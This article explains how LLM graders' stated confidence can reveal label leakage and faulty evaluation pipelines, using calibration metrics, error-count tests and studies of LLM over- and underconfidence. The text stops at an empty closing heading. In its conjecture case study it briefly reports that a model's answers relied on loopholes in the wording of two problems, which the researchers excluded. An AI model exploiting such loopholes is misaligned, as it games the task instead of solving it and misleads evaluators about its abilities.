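# Using stated confidence to detect broken graders and leaky evaluation pipelines

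## What a grader's confidence says about how often it should be right

An automated grader is a program that judges output, usually text from another AI system. Its verdict may be "correct" or "incorrect", "safe" or "unsafe", or "response A is better than response B". *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes two common uses of graders, which are to supply the reward signal when developers train models and to rank models when developers decide which to deploy. To test a grader, its makers run it on items that already have a recorded answer, called the reference label. The full set of reference labels is the answer key, and the share of items on which the verdict matches the label is the grader's agreement with the key.

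Many graders give each verdict a confidence, which is a probability that the verdict is right. These confidences imply how often the grader should agree with the key. A grader that is 90% sure of every verdict should be wrong about one time in ten. If it almost never disagrees with the key, one possible explanation is a fault in the evaluation.

Suppose a judge model marks 100 exam answers as correct or incorrect. It states 90% confidence in each verdict, and all 100 verdicts match a key that human markers wrote. By the judge's own figures each verdict had a 10% chance of being wrong, so the expected error count was 100 × 0.1 = 10. If errors fall independently of one another, the chance of none at all is 0.9 to the power 100, or about 0.00003, which is roughly one in 38,000. Several things could lie behind the result:

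- The judge was lucky.
- The judge is underconfident, meaning that it is right more often than its stated confidence implies. A judge that is really right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 items.
- The errors do not fall independently. If the answers resemble one another, the judge may get nearly all of them right or a great many wrong together, and error-free runs are then less rare.
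- The reference labels reached the judge through its training data or its prompt. This is label leakage.
- The key depends on the judge, because the same model or a close relative wrote some of the labels, or because the human markers saw the judge's verdicts first.
- A filter removed the items on which judge and key differed.
- The scoring code has a bug, and compares the key with itself or counts unreadable verdicts as matches.

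The figure of 0.00003 is evidence that at least one of three things is true: the grader's 90% confidence is miscalibrated, its errors are not independent, or the pipeline is faulty. It does not show which.

### Where the confidence comes from

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted with the item and the marking criteria. Radharapu and colleagues use three formats for comparing two responses. The judge reasons in writing and then names the better response, or gives each response a score, or rates the pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better".

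The simplest way to get a confidence from such a judge is to ask for a number along with the verdict. A language model also assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so when the judge writes "correct", software can read the probability of that token, say 0.97. A third way is to run the judge several times on the same item and take the share of runs that reach the same verdict.

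These methods can give very different numbers for the same judge. Over 490 pairs of responses, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that stated probabilities differed from the observed win rates by 0.12 on average, and token probabilities by 0.27. In other comparisons token probabilities came closer, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which method comes closer can depend on how the measurement is done, even when the answers stay the same. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that many commercial models do not expose token probabilities, and that these probabilities rise above 0.999 when the judge has to reply in a fixed data format.

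Which confidence is used matters a lot for the 100 exam answers. If every verdict has a token probability of 0.999, the expected number of errors is 0.1 and the chance of a perfect score is 90%. Anyone who draws conclusions from a perfect score therefore has to say which confidence they used.

A classifier is a narrower kind of grader, trained on a fixed set of labels, that returns a probability for each label instead of writing text. It first computes a raw score for each label. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*). The label with the highest probability is the verdict, and its probability is the confidence. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with this kind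 of output on whether a response contains a hallucination (invented or unsupported content). With two labels, the confidence is always at least 50%.

A reward model gives each response a single number, its reward. Developers train it on human preferences, so that responses people liked better get higher rewards. The reward of one response is not a probability of anything, as Roitman points out. A probability appears only when two responses meet, through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) describes as the typical basis of reward modelling:

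P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards. If A gets 3.2 and B gets 1.0, the difference is 2.2, exp(−2.2) is about 0.11, and the probability is 1/1.11, or about 0.90, so the verdict "A is better" carries 90% confidence. Rewards of 13.2 and 11.0 would give the same result, because the model depends only on the score difference, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes. This confidence is a forecast of which response people prefer, which may not be the correct one, and it needs checking against results. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) checks it for Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, using prompts with four responses, one of them correct.

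### Calibration and how to measure it

A grader is calibrated if a fraction p of the verdicts it gives with confidence p are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of verdicts and is separate from accuracy. A model that always gives 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody can tell in advance which of its answers are wrong. An overview by appliedAI describes the opposite case, a classifier that is always right but gives a confidence barely above chance. It would produce a large mismatch between confidence and agreement even if nothing were wrong with the evaluation.

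Suppose three graders mark the same 20 items, and each gives 60% confidence on ten items and 90% on the other ten. Each grader then has a mean confidence of 75% and an expected error count of five.

| Grader | Matches at 60% | Matches at 90% | Agreement | Agreement surplus | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 90% | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.105 |
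| B | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 60% | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| C | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | +0.05 | 0.15 | 0.185 |

A reliability diagram plots these results. Each point represents a bin of verdicts with similar confidence, with the bin's mean confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct verdicts on the vertical axis. A calibrated grader's points lie on the diagonal. Both of grader A's points, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.9, 1.0), lie above it, which indicates underconfidence. Both of grader B's points lie below it, which indicates overconfidence. Grader C has one point above the diagonal and one below.

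Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average across bins of the absolute difference between the share correct and the mean confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the verdicts. For grader A that is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.15. Graders B and C also have an ECE of 0.15, because the absolute value ignores the sign of each difference. ECE alone therefore cannot distinguish a grader that is right suspiciously often from one that is wrong too often.

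The Brier score works on single verdicts and needs no bins. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. At 90% confidence, a correct verdict scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. The average score is lowest when the stated confidence matches the true probability. In Roitman's example, where an email has a 70% chance of being spam, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while forecasts of 90% and 50% both score 0.25. Since overstating and understating can give the same score, the Brier score doesn't show the direction of the error either. A leak can also improve the score. In the exam example, 100 matches out of 100 give a Brier score of 0.01, while 90 out of 100 without a leak, at the same confidence, give 0.09.

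Detecting an improbably good result therefore requires a signed measure. The agreement surplus is observed agreement minus mean stated confidence on the same items. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this quantity as expected signed calibration error and notes that its absolute value never exceeds the ECE. Some papers, including one by Liu and colleagues, subtract agreement from confidence instead, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

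The surplus also has a weakness, because opposite gaps cancel. Grader C is underconfident at 60% and overconfident at 90%, so its surplus is only +0.05. *V-ECE* (2026) deals with this by reporting the underconfident and overconfident parts of the error separately, which for grader C are 0.10 and 0.05. Their sum is the ECE and their difference is the surplus.

Positive and negative surpluses also cancel in practice. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) examined a classifier on 1,065 items. On questions with eleven or more options, its mean confidence was 0.947 and its score was 72.2%, a surplus of −0.225. On questions with three to five options, the surplus was +0.054. Over all the items it was −0.027, which looks harmless. Overconfidence in one part of a benchmark could similarly hide a leak in another, so it is worth computing the surplus for each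 type of item as well as for the whole set.

### From item to published score

Between the grader's verdict and the published score stands a chain of files and scripts, and the reference labels pass through most of it. A typical evaluation runs like this:

1. The evaluators collect items and give each an identifier. Liu and colleagues took 9,852 from six existing datasets.
2. People or models produce the reference labels, and the evaluators store them under the same identifiers. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, at least two people labelled each of 300 answers, a majority vote settled disagreements, and a third annotator stepped in where necessary. Liu and colleagues instead converted annotations that the datasets already had into yes-or-no labels.
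3. A script builds the grader's input from the item. The stored labels have to stay out of it. Liu and colleagues withheld both the labels and the passages that annotators had marked as errors.
4. The grader returns a verdict and a confidence, and a script extracts both from the reply and saves them.
5. Another script joins verdicts to labels by identifier.
6. The evaluators filter the items, dropping duplicates, unreadable replies or disputed labels. Some do this before the grader runs. Khan and Misri's data, for instance, leave out every item on which two labelling passes by the same language model disagreed.
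7. The scoring code compares each verdict with its label and counts the matches.
8. The evaluators average the results, sometimes by category, and publish a score.

Agreement can rise at several of these points without a bug or anyone intending it. Disputed items are probably harder than average, so dropping them should raise agreement. Whether the surplus also grows depends on whether the grader is more confident on the remaining items.

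Reviewing the key after the grader has run has a more definite effect. For *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of invented code, the researchers labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's output, then re-examined every response where they disagreed with the judge. The judge agreed with the resulting labels on 94% of responses. The review may well have corrected real mistakes. But because it covered only the disagreements, it could raise agreement but not lower it, and any mistakes the judge and the researchers shared stayed in the key.

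### Accuracy and agreement

A grader's confidence is its estimate of how likely its verdict is to be right, but the scoring code can check only whether the verdict matches the recorded label. The rate of agreement with the labels equals the grader's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, only if the labels contain no errors or if the errors happen to cause as many right verdicts to be scored wrong as wrong verdicts to be scored right.

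Researchers often use "accuracy" both for how often a grader is right and for how often it agrees with the labels. *AMA-Bench* reports its judge's 92.67% match with human labels as accuracy. Khan and Misri also use the word, but warn that language models made their labels, so "accuracy" means agreement with those models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) discloses that people labelled only 15 of the 54 directories in one of its benchmarks, and that a model tuned to match human scores labelled the other 39. Most of that benchmark therefore measures agreement with the model.

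A grader's accuracy can differ enough from its rate of agreement with a reference to matter. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) used a language-model judge to mark answers to questions about medical images. On 128,613 items with short, fixed answers, the judge agreed 97.9% of the time with a simple program that checks whether the answer text matches. One of the researchers reviewed 150 of the 2,682 disagreements and found the judge right in 91.3% of them, because the program mishandled synonyms and formatting. Projected to all the items, that puts the judge's accuracy at 99.8% or more. The projection assumes that the judge and program were right wherever they agreed, which nobody checked.

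Even careful people differ when marking takes judgement. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests AI responses for violations of a rubric. In a validation exercise, pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.9% of comparisons, and the judge agreed with the annotators on 86.7%. A judge that matched one annotator on every comparison would have agreed with that annotator more often than a second human did.

Errors in the human key also change how many disagreements to expect on the 100 exam answers. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), whose main results rest on labels that a language model produced, uses the agreement between those labels and human ones to estimate what its graders would score against human labels. Similar arithmetic works here. Suppose 5% of the key is wrong, and the judge's errors are independent of the key's. A judge that is right 90% of the time then matches the key when both are right (0.90 × 0.95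 = 0.855) and, with only two possible labels, when both are wrong (0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005). The expected agreement is 86%, so the judge should have disagreed with the key about 14 times instead of ten. Even a perfect judge would have disagreed about five times.

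## Counting expected errors and testing for too few

In the 100-answer exam example, every verdict had the same confidence and none was wrong. Real graders vary their confidence from item to item and usually make some errors. A more general test compares the number of errors that the confidences imply with the number that occurred.

### The expected number of errors

Let c be the grader's confidence in one verdict. If the grader is calibrated, that verdict is wrong with probability 1 − c. Counting an error as 1 and a correct verdict as 0, the average for the item is 1 − c and the variance is c(1 − c). Averages always add up across items, and variances add up if the errors are independent. For the whole set, then:

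expected errors = sum of (1 − c)

variance of the number of errors = sum of c(1 − c)

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which shows how far chance typically moves the count from its expected value.

Suppose a judge marks 200 answers at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Expected errors | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 0.85 | 60 | 9 | 7.65 |
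| 0.70 | 40 | 12 | 8.40 |
| All | 200 | 26 | 20.80 |

The standard deviation is √20.8, or 4.56, so a calibrated judge would usually make between about 17 and 35 errors. This judge disagrees with the key on only nine answers. It agrees on 95.5% of answers with a mean confidence of 87%, so its agreement surplus is 0.085. Over 200 answers, that is 17 fewer errors than expected.

The p-value is the probability of nine or fewer errors under the null hypothesis, which is that the judge is calibrated and its errors are independent. The test is one-sided because only a shortage of errors counts against the null hypothesis here. An excess would point to overconfidence or a different kind of fault. Anyone who would act on an excess as well as a shortage should double the p-value.

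### Computing the p-value

When each item has its own error probability and the errors are independent, the number of errors follows the Poisson-binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k errors is the sum of the probabilities of every possible set of k wrong verdicts. Computing this sum directly is infeasible, since there are about 1.2 × 10^15 ways to choose nine verdicts out of 200.

A recursion gives the same answer by adding one verdict at a time. After a new verdict with confidence c, there are k errors in total if there were already k and the new verdict is right, or if there were k − 1 and it is wrong:

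new P(k) = c × old P(k) + (1 − c) × old P(k − 1)

For example, three verdicts might have confidences of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70. After the first verdict, the probabilities of zero and one error are 0.95 and 0.05. After the second, the probability of zero errors is 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.8075, and the probability of one error is 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.185. After the third, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three errors are 0.565, 0.372, 0.061 and 0.002.

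*Sequential Monte Carlo algorithms for agent-based models of disease transmission* (2021) derives this kind of recursion and shows that its computation grows with the square of the number of items. Computing the judge's p-value takes less, because it requires only the probabilities of zero to nine errors.

Verdicts with equal confidence can also be grouped. The number of errors in each group follows a binomial distribution, and combining the three distributions gives the distribution of the total. *Approximating the Sum of Independent Non-Identical Binomial Random Variables* (2017) describes this method and warns that rounding errors can make it unstable when there are many groups.

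Either way, the exact p-value for nine errors is 0.000028, or about one in 35,000. Three common approximations give larger values.

| Method | p-value |
|---|---|
| Exact Poisson-binomial | 0.000028 |
| Binomial, with every verdict at the mean confidence of 0.87 | 0.000050 |
| Poisson with a mean of 26 | 0.00011 |
| Normal with continuity correction | 0.00015 |

The normal approximation replaces the distribution with a bell curve of the same mean and standard deviation. The count takes only whole values and the curve is continuous, so the usual correction is to measure from 9.5 instead of 9, which gives z = (9.5 − 26)/4.56 = −3.6. The bell curve is symmetrical, but the true distribution has a longer tail on the side of many errors, so the curve overstates the chance of very few. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019) reviews bounds on the approximation's error. These bounds limit the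 absolute error anywhere on the curve, so they help little with a probability as small as one in 35,000. All four methods show that nine errors are far too few for chance, but the exact calculation takes so little computation that there is little reason to use anything else.

### Counting within confidence bands

The total does not show where the errors are missing. Repeating the count at each level of confidence does. Suppose the nine errors fall like this:

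| Confidence | Expected errors | Observed errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 0.85 | 9 | 3 | 0.015 |
| 0.70 | 12 | 2 | 0.0001 |

Ten of the 17 missing errors come from the 40 verdicts with the lowest stated confidence, 0.70. Agreement with the key is nearly the same in every band, at 96%, 95% and 95%. A judge that was simply too cautious would probably still make more mistakes where its confidence was lower. Here its confidence barely predicts which verdicts will match the key, so the 0.70 items are a good place for an investigator to start.

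Checking each band separately matters even more when too many errors in one band offset too few in another. Suppose the same judge makes 16 errors at 0.95, eight at 0.85 and two at 0.70. The total is 26, exactly as expected, and the p-value for the whole set is above one half. Yet a calibrated judge would make 16 or more errors in the top band only about four times in 100,000, and two or fewer in the bottom band about once in 10,000. This could happen if the judge was overconfident on items it found easy and had seen the labels of the hard ones.

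Testing each band separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. With three bands and a threshold of 0.01 in each, a sound evaluation would fail at least one test up to 3% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0033 here. In the table, the 0.70 band's p-value of 0.0001 is below even this stricter threshold, while the 0.85 band's p-value of 0.015 is above both.

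Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, also run binomial tests within bands, checking each stated probability against the outcomes in its band. They report the percentage of probabilities that the test rejects. They don't correct for multiple tests, because they want to measure calibration, not raise an alarm. For a calibrated model, the percentage should on average equal the test's false-alarm rate.

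Analysts should fix the bands before anyone looks at the results. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) point out in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* that a free choice of bands lets an analyst fudge the outcome, on purpose or by accident. When they tested an image classifier on single categories of about 1,300 images each, the calibration errors changed greatly with the number of bands.

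### How many items the test needs

High stated confidence implies few expected errors, so a perfect score is not very surprising. If the confidence is c on each of n items, the chance of no errors is c to the power n. The table gives the smallest n at which a perfect score has a p-value below 0.01.

| Confidence | Items needed | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 21 | 4.2 |
| 0.90 | 44 | 4.4 |
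| 0.95 | 90 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 4.6 |

The last column hardly changes. For any mixture of confidences, the chance of no errors is at most e^−E, where E is the expected number of errors, and e^−4.6 is about 0.01. A perfect score on a set with at least 4.6 expected errors therefore always gives a p-value of about 0.01 or less. Sixty verdicts at 0.95 confidence have only three expected errors, so even a perfect score gives a p-value of 0.046.

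The test needs 4,603 items at a confidence of 0.999, and some judges' token probabilities exceed that level. With such confidences, a small benchmark could leak every label without the test detecting it.

Faults that remove only some of the errors are harder to detect. With 100 verdicts at 0.90, the p-value falls below 0.01 only if there are three errors or fewer. The test therefore detects a fault that raises the true rate of agreement from 90% to 95% about 26% of the time, and one that raises it to 98% about 86% of the time. With 500 verdicts, the cut-off is 34 errors, and the test detects the rise to 95% about 97% of the time.

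Very large sets have the opposite problem. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* warns that with enough data a calibration test will always reject, because no real dataset fits the theory perfectly. Suppose a grader gives 90% confidence to 100,000 verdicts and 90.5% of them match the key. It makes 9,500 errors instead of the expected 10,000, which is 5.3 standard deviations too few. But the surplus in accuracy is only half a percentage point, which slight underconfidence could easily explain. Reports should therefore always give the surplus alongside the p-value.

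### Spiegelhalter's test and cumulative tests

Statisticians had tests of calibration long before language models existed. Spiegelhalter (1986), in *Probabilistic prediction in patient management and clinical trials*, built one from the Brier score. Let y be 1 if a verdict matches the key and 0 if it does not. The score then splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (y − c)(1 − 2c) + average of c(1 − c)

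As *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* explains, the first part averages zero for a calibrated forecaster, so the second part is the expected score. For the 200 answers, that is 20.8/200 = 0.104. With four, three and two errors in the three bands, the judge's actual Brier score is 0.0585, which is better than the score expected from its stated confidences.

Spiegelhalter's z divides the sum of (y − c)(1 − 2c) by its standard deviation, the square root of the sum of (1 − 2c)²c(1 − c). Here it is −9.1/2.99 = −3.0, with a one-sided p-value of 0.0012. The z-score for the error count, without the continuity correction, is −3.7.

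The difference comes from the factor 1 − 2c. Its size is 0.9 for a verdict at 95% confidence, 0.4 at 70% and zero at 50%, so Spiegelhalter's z gives the least weight to the verdicts where this judge's errors are missing. If a judge gives 50% confidence to every yes-or-no item and matches the key every time, Spiegelhalter's z is zero divided by zero, while the error count gives a p-value below 0.01 after seven items.

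*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* cites an experiment that deliberately worsened a classifier's calibration. Spiegelhalter's z gave weaker evidence of the miscalibration than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, an older test that uses bands. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) adds that z measures calibration only as a whole, so opposite errors can offset each other. For the judge with 26 errors in the wrong places, z is +1.7, below the usual two-sided cut-off of 1.96.

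Spiegelhalter's test has mostly detected forecasters whose Brier scores were worse than their own probabilities implied, which makes z positive. A leak would tend to push z in the negative direction. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* applied the test to five methods of predicting whether a repeated experiment would again find a significant result. On 73 psychology studies, z was between 5.2 and 10.0. On 18 economics studies, it was between 0.8 and 2.5, and only two of the five methods had p-values below 0.05.

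Cumulative tests handle cancellation without dividing the verdicts into confidence bands. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues sort the verdicts by confidence and keep a running total of y − c. For a calibrated grader, the total stays close to zero. A long climb means the grader is right more often than its stated confidence implies over that range, and a long fall means it is right less often. The final total is the number of missing errors, with the same variance as before.

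Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues' first statistic is the greatest distance of the running total from zero, and their second is the gap between its highest and lowest points. They take the large-sample distributions of both from the theory of Brownian motion (a continuous random walk). Neither test requires choosing bands, and both keep gaining power as the sample grows.

For the judge with nine errors, the running total is +10 after the verdicts at 0.70, +16 after those at 0.85 and +17 at the end. Seventeen is 3.7 standard deviations, and the large-sample p-value for a greatest distance that large is about 0.0004. That is roughly four times the normal p-value for the plain count, because the cumulative test allows for a deviation in either direction and at any point in the list. For the judge with 26 errors, the total climbs to +11 before falling back to zero. This gives a p-value of about 0.03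 at most, even though the plain count showed no deviation.

The plain count is therefore better at detecting a general shortage of errors, and a cumulative test is a useful second check for faults that affect only part of the confidence range.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The same sum is also useful when there is no answer key. Companies that run classifiers often learn the right answers late or never, but still want to know how well the classifier is doing. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) studies the simplest method, average confidence, which estimates a batch's accuracy as its mean confidence. Multiplying the estimated error rate by the batch size gives the expected error count.

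They prove that this estimate is right on average if the confidences are calibrated, and that it converges to the true accuracy as the batch grows. If errors are also independent, the Poisson-binomial distribution gives a range around the estimate. They checked the ranges on simulated verdicts, drawing each outcome with exactly the stated probability. In 10,000 trials for each batch size from 100 to 500, the 95% range contained the actual accuracy roughly 95% of the time. This confirms the arithmetic, but the simulated confidences were calibrated by design, and a real grader's may not be.

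In a second experiment, they trained seven types of classifier on artificial data and then gave them batches of 500 items with a growing share of hard ones. On the simpler of two tasks, the estimate was off by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 1.3 after they recalibrated the confidences on separate data. On the other task, it was off by 6.1 points, or 4.2 after recalibration. Much of the error on that task came from two classifiers that were too simple for it. The estimate for one of them, a logistic regression, was still off by 26.8 points on the hardest batches after recalibration. Across classifiers and batches, the error of the recalibrated estimates correlated with the calibration error at 0.98 and 0.99 on the two tasks.

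*Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) extends the method, as confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), to classifiers that answer yes or no. The score S is the probability that the true answer is yes, so a "yes" verdict is wrong with probability 1 − S and a "no" verdict with probability S. Adding up these error probabilities separately for the "yes" and "no" verdicts gives the expected numbers of false positives and false negatives. For a grader that labels responses safe or unsafe, comparing these with the observed numbers would show which kind of error occurs less often than expected.

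CBPE was tested on eight real datasets, each with some test items from the same source as the training data and some from a different source. For items from the same source, the average error in estimated accuracy was at most 0.41 percentage points. For items from a different source, it ranged from 0.05 to 31.6 points.

The worst case was ASSISTments, a dataset from an online tutoring platform. The classifier's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.6% on the unfamiliar items, while its confidences still implied about 90%. In a batch of 500, the formula would have predicted about 49 errors when there were about 207. Overconfidence like this wouldn't be mistaken for a leak, because it produces more errors than predicted. Underconfidence on an unfamiliar benchmark would produce fewer, and the test for too few errors couldn't distinguish it from a fault in the pipeline.

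Both papers exclude cases where the relation between items and right answers changes after training, because confidences learned under the old relation cannot reveal the new accuracy. A grader faces such a change when a benchmark's marking criteria differ from those the grader learned.

### One hundred conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) used the error count to test a language model's confidence, but found far too many failures instead of too few. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each a probability of success on August 12, 2026, and worked on them until September 1. Its solutions came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

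The researchers then dropped 13 problems. Eight were already solved when the model gave its probabilities, three had no clear true-or-false statement, and two had loopholes in their wording that the model's answers relied on. For the other 87, the probabilities added up to 53.67 expected successes, but the model solved nine. The researchers calculated the Poisson-binomial probability of nine or fewer successes as 1.1 × 10^−24.

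| Stated probability | Problems | Expected successes | Observed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 22.1 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 11.8 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 12.3 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 6.6 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The shortfall appears in every band, so the total does not include an excess in one band that offsets a shortfall in another. The success rate still tends to rise with the stated probability, so the stated probabilities helped to rank the problems.

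The probability of 10^−24 assumes that the problems were independent, and Khaitan and colleagues say that they were not fully independent. One argument settled two linked problems and another settled three, so five of the nine successes came from two ideas. By a rough calculation, independent outcomes give a standard deviation of about 4.4, which puts the result ten standard deviations below expectation. If the problems had come in groups of three that always had the same outcome, the standard deviation would be about 7.7 and the result would still be almost six standard deviations below expectation. The probability would then be much larger than 10^−24, but the result would still show overconfidence.

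Dropping problems after the model had worked on them could also bias a count, particularly the two dropped because of its answers. Here it makes little difference, since with all 100 problems and every solution included, the model solved 13 against an expected 62.

The model gave these probabilities before it started, as forecasts of its own success, whereas a grader states its confidence in a verdict it has just given. The calculation is the same, but the mathematicians' case is easier to interpret because leaked solutions would have added successes and so could not explain a shortage.

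### The four premises

A very small p-value for too few errors shows that the data fit badly with a set of assumptions taken together. For the test to point to a fault in the pipeline, four premises have to hold:

1. The grader's confidence is calibrated on these items. If it is underconfident, the sum of (1 − c) is larger than the number of errors it really tends to make.
2. The errors are independent. Without independence the expected count stays the same, but the variance can be much larger, and a very low count is then less surprising.
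3. The answer key is right, so that disagreements with it are the grader's errors.
4. Nobody selected the items by outcome, for example by removing those on which the grader and the key disagreed.

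## When the stated confidence itself is wrong

Language models don't meet the first premise, calibrated confidence. They tend to be overconfident on hard material, which can hide a fault, and many are underconfident on easy material, which produces fewer errors than their stated confidence predicts, just as a leak does.

### The hard-easy effect

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to answer questions and state the probability that each answer was right. Five were reasoning models, such as GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six were chat models, such as GPT-4o. The researchers committed to their analysis before collecting the data. Across the question sets, the models' mean confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

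Whether the models were overconfident or underconfident depended on the questions. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where accuracy was only 58.6%. On science trivia and SAT reading comprehension, all of them except the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, were underconfident. The researchers warn that these datasets are public and the answers may have been in the models' training data. A leak could therefore explain part of the amount by which accuracy exceeded stated confidence.

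The paper's own test, LifeEval, is less open to this doubt. It gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death, then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability for every guess. A model that had memorized the tables could have guessed better, but then it should also have been more confident.

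| Allowed error | Mean stated confidence | True probability | Agreement surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% | −0.246 |
| 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% | +0.115 |

Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. People become more overconfident as questions get harder, and they are underconfident on easy ones.

The usual explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Suppose half of a grader's items are easy, so that its verdicts are right 95% of the time, and half are hard, so that they are right 65% of the time. The grader gets an impression of how hard each item is, but the impression is wrong for one item in four. Among the items that seem easy, the share of right verdicts is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 87.5%. Among those that seem hard, it is 72.5%. A grader that states exactly these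 two numbers is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, yet its results split like this:

| Items | Mean stated confidence | Share right | Agreement surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 83.75% | 95% | +0.1125 |
| Hard | 76.25% | 65% | −0.1125 |
| All | 80% | 80% | 0 |

If a grader mistakes some easy items for hard ones, its confidence on easy items falls towards its overall average. A benchmark of only easy items will then show a surplus of accuracy over confidence, even if the grader is calibrated on its usual mix of items.

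If this explanation is right, models with less noisy confidence should show a weaker effect, and in LifeEval they did. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. When the best achievable probability fell by ten percentage points, overconfidence rose by about 1.7 points in the reasoning models and 7.3 points in the chat models. Rounding adds to the noise, and the chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models.

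Training a model to state better probabilities may not remove the effect. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small reasoning models stated one of a few high confidences for most answers, right or wrong, and a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5%. The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that penalized miscalibration. Its average calibration improved, but its confidence still hardly changed with difficulty. Its accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, while its mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

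### False alarms on easy benchmarks

The test from the previous section would raise a false alarm on LifeEval's easiest questions. For 200 items at 80.5% confidence, the expected number of errors is 39, but a model that is right 92% of the time makes 16. The standard deviation is 5.6, so z is about −4, and the exact p-value is about 0.000005. Nothing is wrong with the evaluation, and a larger sample would make the p-value even smaller.

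Newer models show the same problem. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six of them a simple chart-reading quiz, with 102 scored answers per model. The expected error counts below follow from the mean confidences.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy | Expected errors | Observed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% | 10.9 | 3 |
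| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.9% | 97.1% | 2.1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 96.1% | 10.3 | 4 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 93.6% | 95.1% | 6.5 | 5 |
| Grok-4.6 | 88.7% | 94.1% | 11.5 | 6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% | 2.2 | 16 |

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol each made three errors. If every answer is assigned the model's mean confidence, the p-value for Fable 5 is about 0.004, while for GPT-5.6-sol there is no shortage. The p-value for Fable 5 is somewhat too small, because the quiz has 34 questions in three variants each, and answers to variants of the same question are unlikely to be independent. But the contrast between the two models comes entirely from how they state their confidence.

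Sánchez also had the models search for answers in a folder of financial documents that included many irrelevant files. Fable 5's mean confidence was about 88%, almost the same as on the quiz, but only about 80% of its answers were scored as correct. The scoring script rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so the true figure is probably a little higher. Even then, the model would look suspiciously accurate on the quiz and overconfident on the document search.

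In both studies the models were answering questions, and a judge's confidence in its verdict on someone else's answer might behave differently. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the task closest to grading gave the models a question and an answer that was false about half the time. On average, the models gave too high a probability that the answer was correct. This shows leniency towards wrong answers, which is different from overconfidence in a verdict because a judge can also be too sure that a good answer is wrong.

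### Questions nobody should be able to answer

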